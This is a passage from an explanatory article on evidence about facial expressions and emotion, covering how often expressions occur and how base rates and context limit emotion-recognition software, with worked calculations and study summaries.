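The correlation between being angry and scowling in this table is .30. Angry people scowl more than four times as often as the others, a difference that would hardly ever arise by chance. Yet a program that labeled every scowling person angry and everyone else not angry would classify 123 of the 200 people correctly, compared with about 100 for coin tosses. It would miss 70 of the 100 angry people.

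A scowl is weaker evidence of anger when few people are angry. In an office of 2,000 people, 100 of them angry, if 30 of the angry people and 133 of the other 1,900 scowl, fewer than one scowling person in five is angry. A program that labeled every scowling person as angry would be right about 1,797 people, while one that never reported anger would be right about 1,900.

The invented 7 per cent matters as much as the 30, but there is little evidence on the true figure. Barrett and colleagues explain that the earlier versions of the meta-analysis could not estimate specificity because most published studies do not report how often an expression appeared when the emotion was absent.

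### How often angry people scowl

Most published figures for how often people scowl when angry lie between a quarter and a third. Barrett gave about 25 per cent in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, which announced the 2019 review. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* attributes to Barrett's team a figure of 30 per cent for adults in urban cultures. The highest figure, about 35 per cent, appears in Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* and includes people who made only some of the movements of a scowl. Part of the spread probably comes from differences in how much of a scowl counts as one, but by all three figures, most angry people do not scowl.

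This statistic is easy to reverse by mistake. *What's Not Written on Your Face*, a summary of the review for readers interested in AI, reports that "a scowl indicates anger only 30 percent of the time", but the 30 per cent is the share of angry people who scowl. The share of scowling people who are angry was 81 per cent in the invented experiment and 18 per cent in the invented office, although the rates of scowling were the same in both.

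### Actors who knew the whole story

Many studies of posed expressions prompt people with a single sentence, such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it". So little detail may invite a stereotype. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied richer prompts in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. They used photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given professional actors detailed scenes to play. In one scene, a biker walks out of a bar just as somebody in a Porsche reverses into his Harley. The team analysed 604 of the 731 photographs, leaving out those in which hands covered the face or the head tilted too far.

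A group of 839 people read the scenarios without seeing the faces and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions, among them the basic six, contempt, embarrassment and pride. Three experts scored the action units in the photographs by hand, because certified coders had found that software systematically got certain units wrong. To compare two faces, the researchers calculated a match score:

m = 2 × (action units the faces share) / (total action units in both faces)

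The score for two faces is twice the number of action units (AUs) they share, divided by the total number of units in both. A face with AUs 4, 5 and 7 and another with AUs 4, 7, 23 and 24 share two units out of a total of seven, so they score 4/7, or 0.57. Identical faces score 1, and faces with no units in common score 0.

The team first used a clustering program to group the scenarios by the similarity of their emotion ratings. They tried every number of groups from one to 604 and kept the grouping in which the faces within each group were most alike. If each emotion had its own facial expression, the program should have produced groups close to the 13 categories. It produced 80. In 34 of them the faces matched moderately well, with scores of 0.4 or more, but only one of the 34 resembled the canonical expression of a single emotion, fear. Another resembled a mixture of fear and surprise.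 The faces in another group shared a smile, raised cheeks and tightened eyelids, and their scenarios had evoked happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

This part of the study is weaker than it looks, because ten of the 12 groups with the most uniform faces contained only two to four photographs, and searching for the grouping that makes faces most alike tends to favour tiny groups. In a more informative, direct test, the researchers assigned each scenario to the emotion that readers had rated highest and compared the actor's face with the canonical expression for that emotion. The typical match score was moderate for happiness (0.50), fear (0.44) and surprise (0.44). Awe scored 0.63, but only two scenarios belonged to it. The other nine emotions, including anger, disgust and sadness, scored below 0.4.

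Actors playing anger scowled about 30 per cent of the time, close to the figure for people who are really angry. About half of all the scowls in the photographs belonged to scenes that evoked something other than anger. Of the 604 scenes, 128 (21 per cent) were angry ones, so a scowl raised the chance that a scene was about anger from about one in five to about one in two. A scowl is therefore useful evidence of anger, but a poor basis for deciding whether one person is angry.

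Facial expressions did not match emotions more reliably when the emotions were stronger. When Le Mau and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 444 most intense scenes, the average match with the canonical expressions stayed at about 0.3. The share of canonical expressions that appeared in scenes of the wrong emotion rose from 58 to 77 per cent. This may be because the intense scenes tended to evoke several emotions at once.

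The team also asked new participants to judge the photographs. One group of 842 saw only the faces, and another of 845 saw each face with its scenario. Judgements of the face with its scenario correlated at .84 with judgements of the scenario alone, and at .66 with judgements of the face alone. The scenario therefore influenced what people thought the actor was conveying more than the face did, for every emotion except anger. The face still had some influence, since the correlation with the scenario was not perfect.

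The photographs show actors portraying emotions, and nobody asked the actors what they felt. An actor may also avoid the obvious face because it looks like bad acting, which would lower the match scores. But actors want an audience to understand them, which ought to make their faces clearer than those of people who have no audience. Le Mau and colleagues point out that still photographs lose the movement of an expression, and that actors from other cultures might have made different faces.

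### Positive emotions without a distinctive smile

A typical classifier has only one category, "happy", for nearly all pleasant feelings. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) examined how much facial expressions differ between these feelings. They asked 163 Dutch speakers aged 18 to 34 to recall an event from their own lives for each of 22 positive emotions, from amusement and pride to schadenfreude, or pleasure at another's misfortune. After three days to think of events, each participant sat alone in a room and told the stories to a camera, which took about two and a half hours. Afterwards they watched the recordings and chose, for each emotion, the two to five seconds in which they thought they had expressed it most intensely.

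The study produced 3,541 clips. The commercial program FaceReader scored 25 action units in each, and a certified coder spent about 200 hours checking 264 of the clips by hand. The program agreed well enough with the coder on only ten of the 25 units, so the researchers discarded the rest. That left 35,410 scores, each marking one movement as present or absent in one clip.

People smile a lot when they talk about pleasant things, whichever emotion they are describing. Manokara and colleagues therefore tested whether each movement was more common with one emotion than across all 22. Smiling stood out for eight emotions: amusement, elation, excitement, positive surprise, schadenfreude, sensory pleasure, tenderness and triumph. For nine others, different movements stood out:

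| Emotion | Movements more common than across all 22 emotions |
|---|---|
| Interest | Head turn |
| Determination | Raised chin |
| Pride | Raised outer brows, raised chin |
| Sexual desire | Raised cheeks, closed eyes |
| Moral elevation | Raised inner brows, raised chin, head turn |
| Hope, inspiration | Raised inner and outer brows |
| Gratitude, relief | Raised inner and outer brows, raised chin |

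No movement stood out for the remaining five, which were admiration, awe, being moved, feeling respected and amae, a Japanese term for a pleasant dependence on someone's indulgence.

People do smile when they feel hope or pride, but in these clips they were no more likely to than usual. The lip corners rose in 89 per cent of the amusement clips, 21 per cent more often than in general, so they must have risen in nearly three quarters of all the clips. Tenderness and triumph had the same pattern, a smile with raised cheeks. A system that reported "happy" for each smile would be right that the person was recalling something pleasant, but could not tell which pleasant thing it was.

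The differences are small, as Manokara and colleagues acknowledge. Interest stood out because people turned their heads in 96 per cent of the clips, only 6 per cent more often than usual. The study tested 220 possible links between 22 emotions and ten movements, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, so about 11 would pass by luck alone. It found 46. Most are probably real, but the weakest may not be. Participants also chose their own clips, so they may have favoured moments that matched their idea of how the emotion looks.

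The study gives some support to both main theories. The 13 distinguishable patterns, nine for single emotions and four for pairs of emotions, fit basic emotion theory. Its opponents can point out that no pattern comes close to identifying an emotion, even though the comparison was based on people's own memories and on the moments they had chosen as most expressive.

### Limits of the production evidence

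Noisy measurement could make the link between feelings and faces look weaker than it is. By a standard statistical formula, the observed correlation between two imperfect measures equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, meaning how consistently each measure gives the same result. Barrett and colleagues put agreement between expert coders at nearly .80. There is no agreed figure for self-report, and people sometimes lack words for a feeling or do not notice it, so suppose its reliability is .60. The true correlation behind an observed .30 would then be about .43. That is a real improvement, but 81 per cent of the variation would still be unexplained.

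Reisenzein's review found that the mismatch between feelings and faces did not seem to arise because laboratory emotions are too mild to show or because people hold their expressions back. However, it described the evidence on sadness, anger and fear as very limited. Researchers can disgust people with a film more easily than they can enrage or terrify them, so the best-supported averages are for the emotions that matter least to an employer or a security guard.

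The setting of these experiments is harder to discount. Many participants are alone while they watch a film or talk to a camera, as in the Dutch study, where the researchers arranged privacy to reduce the influence of display rules. If expressions are mainly addressed to other people, such experiments will record fewer of them than people show in ordinary company. Two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match are relevant to this and to the question of mild emotions. Barrett and colleagues report that only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, which also raises the cheeks and which psychologists have long regarded as the sign of real happiness. All eight who did so in the first study were interacting with someone at the time. Whether a fighter was facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being.

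## How often the six expressions appear in everyday life

In a production study, researchers choose which emotion to elicit, but software in an office or a car has to label whatever faces people make. How far its labels can be trusted depends on how common each expression is in that setting. Few researchers have measured this, and Calvo, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2014), in *Recognition of Facial Expressions of Emotion is Related to their Frequency*, knew of no earlier study that had recorded how often the six expressions occur in daily life.

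### The faces that babies see

The most detailed recent count comes from a study of babies at home, led by Katie Hoemann and Jeffrey Girard of the University of Kansas and published in *Communications Psychology* in 2026. The team used existing hour-long recordings, one a month, of infants aged 6 to 17 months. According to KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research*, they classified the faces and expressions each infant saw and looked for exact matches to the canonical expressions.

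The babies seldom saw a full face, and when they did, it rarely matched one of the six expressions exactly. The happiness configuration was the most common, but it appeared for only 12 per cent of the time a full face was visible. In 2024, psychologists who scored action units by hand in video filmed from infants' point of view reported similar results. They found some canonical happy faces and few that matched surprise, anger, fear or disgust.

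Counting partial expressions as well as exact matches raised the average in the meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, so it would presumably find more matches in the babies' homes too. Adults probably smile more around babies than they do at work, and try harder not to scowl, so the 12 per cent may be too high for an office and the share of angry faces too low.

*Longitudinal associations between parental mental health and the duration of visual attention*, a British study of parents and infants at home, also reports that disgust and sadness were rare in both. The most common code for the face was "Face not visible", at about a quarter of the total. Parent and child mostly looked at the food or toy between them rather than at each other.

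### Counts from adult life

Calvo and colleagues asked 30 psychology students in Spain to record the expressions they noticed on other people's faces for three days. Each student carried a sheet with a column for each of the six basic categories and one for any other expression, which they had to name. The students did not ask anyone how they felt.

| Expression | Times noticed | Share of all noticed (%) | Per student per day |
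|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 763 | 31.0 | 8.5 |
| Surprised | 279 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| Sad | 229 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Angry | 213 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| Disgusted | 179 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| Fearful | 84 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Other, pleasant (such as pride or interest) | 397 | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| Other, unpleasant (such as shame or pain) | 318 | 12.9 | 3.5 |

Fear made up 3.4 per cent of the expressions students noted, less than one a day per student, and 29 per cent fitted none of the six words. These are shares of the expressions students noticed, not of all the faces they saw. The sheet had no column for neutral faces, and each student noted only about 27 expressions a day, so fearful faces must have made up far less than 3.4 per cent of all faces.

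The method has other weaknesses. Before they started, the students studied 24 posed photographs of each basic expression, which may have led them to look for faces like these. The sheet also had a row for television and films, so some of the 84 fearful faces may have belonged to actors. Calvo and colleagues found that people recognise an expression faster and more accurately the more often it occurs, and took this as a sign that familiarity helps. But the students may have recorded some expressions less often because those expressions are harder to recognise.

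In an online survey, the same team asked 199 people in Spain and 194 in Finland how often they saw each expression on a typical day. The Spaniards guessed 15 happy faces and more than five angry ones, roughly twice what the students had recorded. The Finns guessed 21 happy faces and about two angry ones. Counts from memory are unreliable, but if the difference between the countries is even partly real, a figure from one country cannot be used for another.

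Other attempts to observe daily life have had similar problems. In 2003 the psychologists Paul Rozin and Adam Cohen had students observe one another and reported that confusion, concentration and worry were common. *Confusion, concentration, and other emotions of interest*, a commentary from the same year, objected that watching fellow students in familiar surroundings must have made these states seem more common than they are. The objection is fair, but other people concentrate too. Offices and classrooms, where employers and schools might want to detect anger, are full of concentrating people who may be scowling.

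The largest gap in the evidence is conversation between adults. In *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller used software to score action units in video calls by 1,315 people. A count of the six expressions would need this sort of material, but they studied how expressive each person was overall and what others thought of them, not how often a canonical fear or anger face appeared.

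One reason for the gap is that coders have to go through the video by hand. In *Towards Scalable and Ecological Methods for Early Social Development Research*, Zhang, Jackson, Gavrila and their colleagues (2026) call this a bottleneck in work with head-mounted cameras on infants, and they test a neural network that estimates expressions in such footage automatically. This would make large counts practical, but the counts would include the network's mistakes, which can outnumber the real cases of a rare expression.

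### Smiles at the bowling alley and on the podium

Happy faces are the most common in every count, but even their frequency depends heavily on the setting. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, observed people at a bowling alley, at an ice hockey game and on the street. Bowlers see the result of a throw while facing the pins, then turn round to their friends. If happiness directly caused smiles, bowlers should smile at the pins after a strike.

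Kraut and Johnston observed bowlers over 1,793 balls and found that they often smiled while looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second set of 166 balls, bowlers seldom smiled while facing the pins but often smiled at their friends. Pedestrians smiled much more when they were talking, and only slightly more in good weather than in bad. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut compares this with the way other primates bare their teeth at members of their own species to appease them or show friendliness.

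*Are smiles a sign of happiness?* (Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols, 2014) gives the percentage chance of seeing a smile in this work and in similar observations that Ruiz-Belda and colleagues published in 2003.

| People observed | While interacting | While not interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers (1979) | 42 | 4 |
| Ice hockey fans (1979) | 27 | 12 |
| Pedestrians (1979) | 62 | 12 |
| Bowlers after a strike (2003) | 78 | 9 |
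| Football fans after a goal (2003) | 70 | 7 |

Emotion played some part. Kraut and Johnston's hockey fans also smiled more after events that favoured their team. But being with other people made a larger and more consistent difference.

Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda (1995) studied Olympic gold medallists during the awards ceremony. The winners smiled for up to 76 per cent of the time while they received their medals or greeted the crowd, but for only 10 per cent while they waited behind the podium and 3 per cent during the national anthem. Some of the medallists later reported feeling about equally happy throughout.

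A basic emotion theorist could argue that display rules made smiles rare during the anthem, since people are supposed to look solemn then. That explanation works less well for the wait behind the podium. Whatever the reason, software that looked for smiles would have missed most of the happiness in both periods.

David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham disputed these field studies in 2006. They reported that 29 of 40 judo fighters photographed just after winning a gold or bronze medal at the Athens Olympics showed a Duchenne smile, the kind with raised cheeks. They argued that the audience was unlikely to have influenced the first expression after a match. Matsumoto later wrote that the study closed a gap, because critics had long asked whether the expressions seen in laboratories occur in real life.

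Crivelli and his co-authors objected that the evidence was 190 of 2,735 still photographs by a professional sports photographer, who chose which moments to capture, and that nobody had separated moments of interaction from the rest. They responded with the two judo studies in which few winners produced Duchenne smiles, where coders worked from video frame by frame. The winners' most common movements were an open mouth (84 and 78 per cent) and a lowered head (62 and 50 per cent), which probably had more to do with exhaustion and straightening a uniform than with joy. Across both studies, 31 of the 33 Duchenne smiles came while the fighter was gesturing to the audience.

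Video of every match is better evidence than a selection of photographs, so the low rates are more believable than the high one. The claim that happiness made no difference has weaker support. Crivelli and colleagues had ratings from only 20 medallists, and those who smiled rated their happiness 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.3 for the others. With so few people, that gap could be real or due to chance.

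The base rate of an expression depends on the situation, so software cannot assume that one rate applies everywhere. A contented employee working alone at a screen may smile as rarely as a bowler facing the pins, but more often when a colleague sits down.

### Six million videos from 144 countries

The best evidence that expressions do follow a regular pattern in ordinary life comes from a study in *Nature* by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues. The study was far too large for human coders. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes the method.

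Raters watched YouTube clips in which one face was highlighted and chose the expressions they saw from a list of labels. They made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. The researchers used the ratings to train a neural network that followed a face over time instead of judging a single frame. They kept the 16 expressions on which it did best, including amusement, awe, triumph, pain, doubt and anger.

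A separate network then sorted three million videos uploaded from mobile phones into 653 contexts, such as weddings, weightlifting and fireworks, using each video's picture, title and description. For each of 12 world regions, the team made a table of how strongly each of the 16 expressions went with each context. They then correlated the tables with one another.

The tables were similar. Amused faces were more common than usual in videos of practical jokes, awed ones in videos of fireworks and triumphant ones in videos of sport. On average, 70 per cent of the associations in one region held across the world. These results could have been misleading, because the context network also processed the faces and might have used a grin to classify a video as a joke. The team therefore repeated the analysis on another three million videos with a network that used only the text, and found a similar,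 slightly weaker pattern.

This seriously challenges the idea that facial movements in daily life are too varied to be informative. Most of the people were not in a laboratory, and nobody had asked them to pose for an experiment. The sample is also much larger than the few dozen or few hundred people in most cross-cultural studies.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, who wrote a commentary for *Nature*, called the use of video and context a step forward but questioned the labels. The raters, all English speakers in India, chose from emotion words such as "anger" rather than descriptions such as "scowl", so they had to infer a feeling before answering. Cosmos' *Do facial expressions transcend culture?* adds that they could see the surroundings, which Barrett considers another problem. A rater who sees a shouting face in a stadium may well choose "triumph" because of the stadium. The text-only check doesn't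 address this, because here the scene influences the expression label, rather than the face influencing the context label.

Cowen and Prasad tested their network for bias on an existing dataset with similar labels and found that it performed consistently across demographic groups. This test can't reveal a bias that both sets of labels share.

The videos also have limits as evidence. People are more likely to film and post a wedding or a prank than an afternoon at a desk. Anyone who knows they are being filmed also has an audience, and people in the bowling and podium studies smiled when they had one. Cowen noted that everyone in the sample had internet access, so the similarities may partly reflect expressions that spread through global media. Neighbouring regions did resemble each other more. The Middle East and India shared 85 per cent of their variation with each other and 54 per cent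 with Canada.

The study measured which expressions are more common than usual in a context, not how common they are. Awed faces could be several times as frequent at fireworks as elsewhere and still appear on only a small minority of spectators. Cowen's results and the babies' recordings can therefore both be right, because an expression may turn up in the same kinds of situation all over the world and still be rare in most of them. Cowen told Scientific American that the team does not know, or claim to know, what a person feels from their facial movements.

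### What rarity does to an alarm

Suppose a program detects 80 per cent of fearful faces and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other faces as fearful. These rates are invented, but would look respectable in a product brochure.

Developers might test a fear-detection program on 600 faces, 100 for each of the six expressions. If it flags 80 of the 100 fearful faces and 25 of the other 500, then 80 of its 105 flags, or 76 per cent, are correct.

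If only one face in a hundred shows fear, the same program has to process 10,000 faces to find 100 fearful ones. It again flags 80 of those, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495. Only 80 of its 575 alarms are right, or 14 per cent, even though it is as good at telling the faces apart as before. If fear appeared at the 3.4 per cent rate that Calvo's students recorded, which leaves out neutral faces, 36 per cent of the alarms would be right.

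The program flags 80 per cent of fearful faces and 5 per cent of other faces, so an alarm multiplies the odds of fear by 16. Odds of 1 to 5 become 16 to 5, and odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99. For half of its alarms to be right when one face in a hundred is fearful, the program would have to cut its false flags from 5 per cent to about 0.8 per cent without missing any more fearful faces. Programs tested on unposed faces already tend to score poorly on the rarer expressions.

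### From a scowl to anger

In that calculation, an alarm is correct if the face had a fearful expression, whether or not the person was afraid. Uncertainty about the expression and uncertainty about the emotion multiply, as the example of anger shows.

This example assumes 40,000 webcam snapshots from an office like the invented one used earlier, where 5 per cent of people are angry. Angry people scowl 30 per cent of the time and everyone else 7 per cent. The software catches 80 per cent of scowls and wrongly labels 5 per cent of other faces as scowls. Only the 30 per cent is a published estimate, from Northeastern University.

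| | Angry | Not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | 2,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |
| Scowls | 600 | 2,660 | 3,260 |
| Scowls that the software flags | 480 | 2,128 | 2,608 |
| Other faces that it flags | 70 | 1,767 | 1,837 |
| All alarms | 550 | 3,895 | 4,445 |

About 59 per cent of the alarms are for real scowls, but only 550 of the 4,445 alarms, or 12 per cent, are for angry people. The software also misses 1,450 of the 2,000 snapshots of angry people.

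Even if the software caught every scowl and flagged nothing else, only 18 per cent of its alarms would fall on angry people, because only 18 per cent of the scowling people in this office are angry. Reading faces more accurately could not raise the figure further. In an experiment where half the participants were angry, by contrast, 73 per cent of the original software's alarms would be right. The calculation assumes that the software's mistakes are unrelated to anger. If it tended to flag people whose faces look stern at rest, the same few workers would get most of the false alarms.

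### Correcting the scores

When the base rate is known, a developer can correct for it without retraining the network. A classifier's score for a word combines two things: how well the face fits the word, and how common the word was in the training data. Dividing the score by the word's share of the training data removes the second, and multiplying by its share in the place of use puts the right figure in. The results then have to add up to one again:

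new p_k = p_k·(q_k / t_k) / (p_1·(q_1 / t_1) + … + p_K·(q_K / t_K))

Here p_k is the original score for word k, t_k is the word's share of the training data and q_k is its share where the software is used. The example assumes a network trained on equal numbers of the six expressions, so every t_k is one sixth and cancels out. The q_k values come from the students' counts in Spain, excluding expressions that fitted none of the six words. The scores in the second column are invented.

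| Word | Original score | Share in daily life | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Surprise | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Happiness | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Sadness | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Anger | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Disgust | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The top label changes from fear to surprise, though the face is the same. Real training sets rarely have the same number of examples for each expression, so a developer would also need the true t_k.

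The correction depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The original scores have to be calibrated, so that half of the faces that score 0.50 for fear have that label. Fearful faces in the office also have to look like those in the training data, which is doubtful if actors posed for the training images. And somebody has to know q_k, but nobody has measured it for most workplaces and schools.

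A developer could try to estimate it from the software's own alarms. If the fear detector flags 5.75 per cent of faces, the true share of fearful faces is the alarm rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

(0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01

That gives the correct figure of one in a hundred, but only because the false-alarm rate is known exactly. If the rate were 4 per cent in this office instead of 5, the same number of alarms would mean that 2.3 per cent of the faces were fearful. An error of one percentage point in the rate more than doubles the estimate, so people still need to check a sample by hand when an expression is rare.

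Even a perfect correction cannot add information to the picture. When fear is very rare, the corrected score for "fear" will almost never be the highest, so the program will avoid false alarms mostly by not reporting fear. A developer who wants to catch the rare cases has to accept many false alarms, and someone then has to use evidence other than the face to find out which of the flagged people are afraid.

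## How context changes what an expression means

Anyone who acts on an alarm from facial expression software also has to consider the context, meaning what the person is doing, what has just happened and who else is there. Smiles are a well-studied example of why context matters, because people smile in many different states.

### The embarrassed smile

An observer who looks closely enough may recognise some kinds of smile without any context. Dacher Keltner argued this about embarrassment in a 1995 study described in the textbook chapter *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions*. He used recordings from an earlier experiment in which people made facial expressions on instruction. He selected participants who reported feeling embarrassed or amused, and coded their face and head movements during the 15 seconds of rest after each expression.

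The embarrassed participants looked down sooner than the amused ones, kept their eyes down for longer and shifted their gaze more. They turned and lowered their heads, touched their faces more often and tried harder to hold back their smiles, for example by pressing their lips together. These movements typically followed an order over about six seconds, starting with the eyes, which dropped and stayed down for roughly four seconds. About a second after they dropped, the person turned away and began to hold back the smile, which showed for only part of the episode. A still image from the middle of this sequence might show little more than a smile.

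Keltner acknowledged that the task was unusual and that some participants may have touched their faces because they were wearing sensors. Viewers also had trouble recognising the embarrassment display. When they described it in their own words, they most often said "sad", then "nervous", and did not say "embarrassed". Viewers did better when they chose from a list of words. When Keltner showed viewers clips of boys aged 12 and 13 taking an IQ test, 68 per cent chose "embarrassment" for the embarrassed African American boys and 53 per cent for the white boys. In 2011 Widen, Russell and colleagues measured the effect of the list directly, using a photograph of the display. With a list, 48 per cent of people chose embarrassment, but only 31 per cent offered that word or a similar one unprompted.

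### Amused, polite and nervous smiles

Ambadar, Cohn and Reed (2008), in *All Smiles are Not Created Equal*, studied smiles that people had not been asked to make. During the recording of the Cohn-Kanade database of facial expressions, 84 of the 100 people performing facial movements on instruction also smiled at the experimenter between tasks. The researchers showed 122 of these smiles to 101 students, who called each one amused, embarrassed, nervous, polite or "other".

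The researchers assigned a smile to a type only if at least half of the students chose that type and no more than a quarter chose any other. That left 53 smiles, and the researchers combined the few embarrassed and nervous ones into one group.

| | Amused | Embarrassed or nervous | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of smiles | 19 | 11 | 23 |
| Raised cheeks, AU6 (%) | 95 | 64 | 48 |
| Open mouth (%) | 89 | 82 | 13 |
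| Average length (seconds) | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Smiles that looked amused lasted about twice as long as those that looked polite, and began and ended more abruptly. People held their heads lower during smiles that looked embarrassed or nervous, as Keltner had found. But they tried to control their smiles about as often when they looked amused as when they looked embarrassed. Eight of the 53 smiles had most of the features on Keltner's list for embarrassment, but the students called only three of them embarrassed.

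The researchers did not ask the people in the clips what they felt, so the table describes how the smiles looked to students. The students did not agree on any meaning for more than half of the smiles, even though they watched each one unfold from a neutral face. Ambadar and colleagues suspect that many of these smiles blended several types, and that knowing the situation would have made the meaning of some of them clear.

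### Smiling at a broken web form

Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, compared people acting frustrated with people who really were. For the acted version, a figure on a screen asked 15 employees of a large company to describe one of their most frustrating experiences and one of their most delightful, and encouraged them to show the feeling in their face and voice.

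For the real version, 27 graduate students believed they were testing a web form. It asked for the date and time without giving the format, then rejected the answer. It also demanded at least 500 characters of autobiography, while a large timer ran in the middle of the screen and a message displayed a made-up statistic, that 94.5 per cent of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. The last task was a series of nearly illegible CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and the form rejected every answer. It then asked the students to explain to the camera why they had been slower than most people.

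About 10 per cent of the people acting frustration smiled, compared with close to 90 per cent of the students who reported strong frustration after their task. The two groups also differed in age and occupation, so acting may not account for the whole gap, but a gap this large is hard to explain by those differences alone.

The students may have been smiling to cope, or out of politeness, since they and the researchers belonged to the same university. Each student was alone in the room, but people can behave as though they have company. Hoque and colleagues cite an experiment by Alan Fridlund in which people who believed a friend was watching the same pleasant video in another room smiled as much as people sitting with a friend.

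The difference between acted and real frustration also affected software. The team trained five programs to tell frustration, delight and a neutral state apart, using measurements of the face and voice averaged over each clip. When trained and tested on the acted clips, the programs were right 82 per cent of the time on average. With the students' clips, the average fell to 42 per cent. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 38 per cent.

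### Telling the smiles apart by their timing

Averaging over a clip discards its timing, so Hoque and colleagues next looked at how smiles grow and fade. They used 34 silent clips of students smiling, 20 recorded while the students struggled with the form and 14 while they watched a video of a baby laughing. Software scored the smile's strength in every frame. The researchers divided each clip into one-second pieces and described each piece with four numbers, including the smile's average strength and how fast it was changing.

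Ten people who watched the same clips without sound recognised 84 per cent of the delighted smiles but only 54 per cent of the frustrated ones, little better than chance. The best program was right 92 per cent of the time and identified every frustrated smile. The most useful measurement was the change in strength over the whole smile. Some delighted smiles built gradually to a peak, while some frustrated people began complaining about the form with a big social smile and then hardly smiled again.

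This is good evidence that facial movements can contain information that people miss. The 92 per cent figure is less reliable. The researchers tested the program on one clip at a time after training it on the rest, which they say can give optimistic results. The program needed inputs of equal length, so they filled out the shorter clips with zeros. Delighted smiles lasted 13.8 seconds on average and frustrated ones 7.5, so the program may have relied partly on length, which could depend more on the length of the baby video than on the feeling. The program also only had to choose between two situations, whereas people at work smile for many other reasons.

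### Do raised cheeks mark a felt smile?

A much simpler test, if it worked, would be to check a single frame for the raised cheeks of the Duchenne smile (AU6), which also narrow the eyes. Many psychologists have held that this movement shows the enjoyment is real. *The Duchenne smile* (1990) provided the classic evidence. Ekman, Davidson and Friesen recorded the faces and brain activity of people watching pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Smiles with AU6 occurred more often during the pleasant films and were related to how much enjoyment people reported, while other smiles were not.

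Ekman and Friesen had made a more cautious claim in 1982. According to Ambadar and colleagues, they warned that a smile without AU6 may not be felt, but that a smile with it may or may not be felt. Much evidence supports the second point. Other researchers have found AU6 in people who were being tickled without enjoying it, in people in pain and in distressed infants. Hoque and colleagues cite a study in which preschool children made more Duchenne smiles when they failed at a task than when they succeeded. In Ambadar's own data, about 36 of the 53 smiles included AU6, and only 18 of those looked amused to the students.

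People can also raise their cheeks while acting. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which Sarah Gunnery and colleagues asked 96 students to act out real pleasure, such as at a good exam grade, or false pleasure, such as at an unwanted gift. Raised cheeks (AU6) appeared in 31 per cent of the "real" smiles and 24 per cent of the "false" ones. At these rates, if half of all smiles were real, a smile with raised cheeks would have a 56 per cent chance of being real, compared with 50 per cent for any smile. Because the students acted both kinds of smile, the figures show what people can put on rather than what they do when pleased.

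AU6 probably marks mostly how strong an expression is, since a broad smile pushes up the cheeks. Viewers in Gunnery's experiment judged the Duchenne smiles more genuine, but largely because the mouth was also more expressive. *Darwin's Duchenne* (Mattson, Cohn and colleagues, 2013) examined Darwin's proposal that narrowed eyes go with strong emotion in infants, whether they are smiling or crying. If so, the movement indicates how intense the feeling is but not whether it is pleasant.

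*Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile* (Girard, Cohn and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest direct test, an analysis of 751 smiles from 136 people during tasks meant to cause amusement, embarrassment, fear and physical pain. AU6 gave some information about whether people felt good, but other features of the smile already supplied it, and its value depended heavily on the task. AU6 was more informative about how pleasant the smile looked to outsiders. In Spice's *Carnegie Mellon study questions influential Duchenne smile hypothesis*, Girard says that Duchenne smiles seem related to the strength of the smile rather than to whether the person is happy.

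*More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* goes further in its reply to psychologists who had argued in 2021 that the Duchenne smile reliably signals positive emotion. It re-examines the studies they cited and reports that none fully supported the idea that these smiles only ever indicate felt pleasure. That is a very strict standard, since a smile can be a useful sign of pleasure even if it sometimes occurs without it. Girard's results are a bigger problem for developers, because they suggest that if a program already measures the strength of a smile, measuring the cheeks as well would add little information about the person's feelings.

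### One face in different surroundings

Another way to study context is to keep the face the same and change what surrounds it. Carroll and Russell did this with stories in 1996. Their participants judged a photographed face together with an account of what had happened to the person. As *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions* summarises the results, a face that looked angry on its own tended to look afraid in a frightening situation, and one that looked sad tended to look disgusted in a disgusting one. (The later study of professional actors likewise found that the scenario influenced viewers more than the face did.)

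In 2008, Hillel Aviezer and colleagues placed the same face, for instance a disgusted one, on bodies in postures of anger or sadness. Steward, Mewton and colleagues (2025) report in *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* that observers tended to see the body's emotion in the face, even though they had been told to concentrate on the face. Ruthger Righart and Beatrice de Gelder found a similar effect with backgrounds. Observers recognised a disgusted face more often in front of rotting rubbish than in front of flowers, even when told to ignore the scene.

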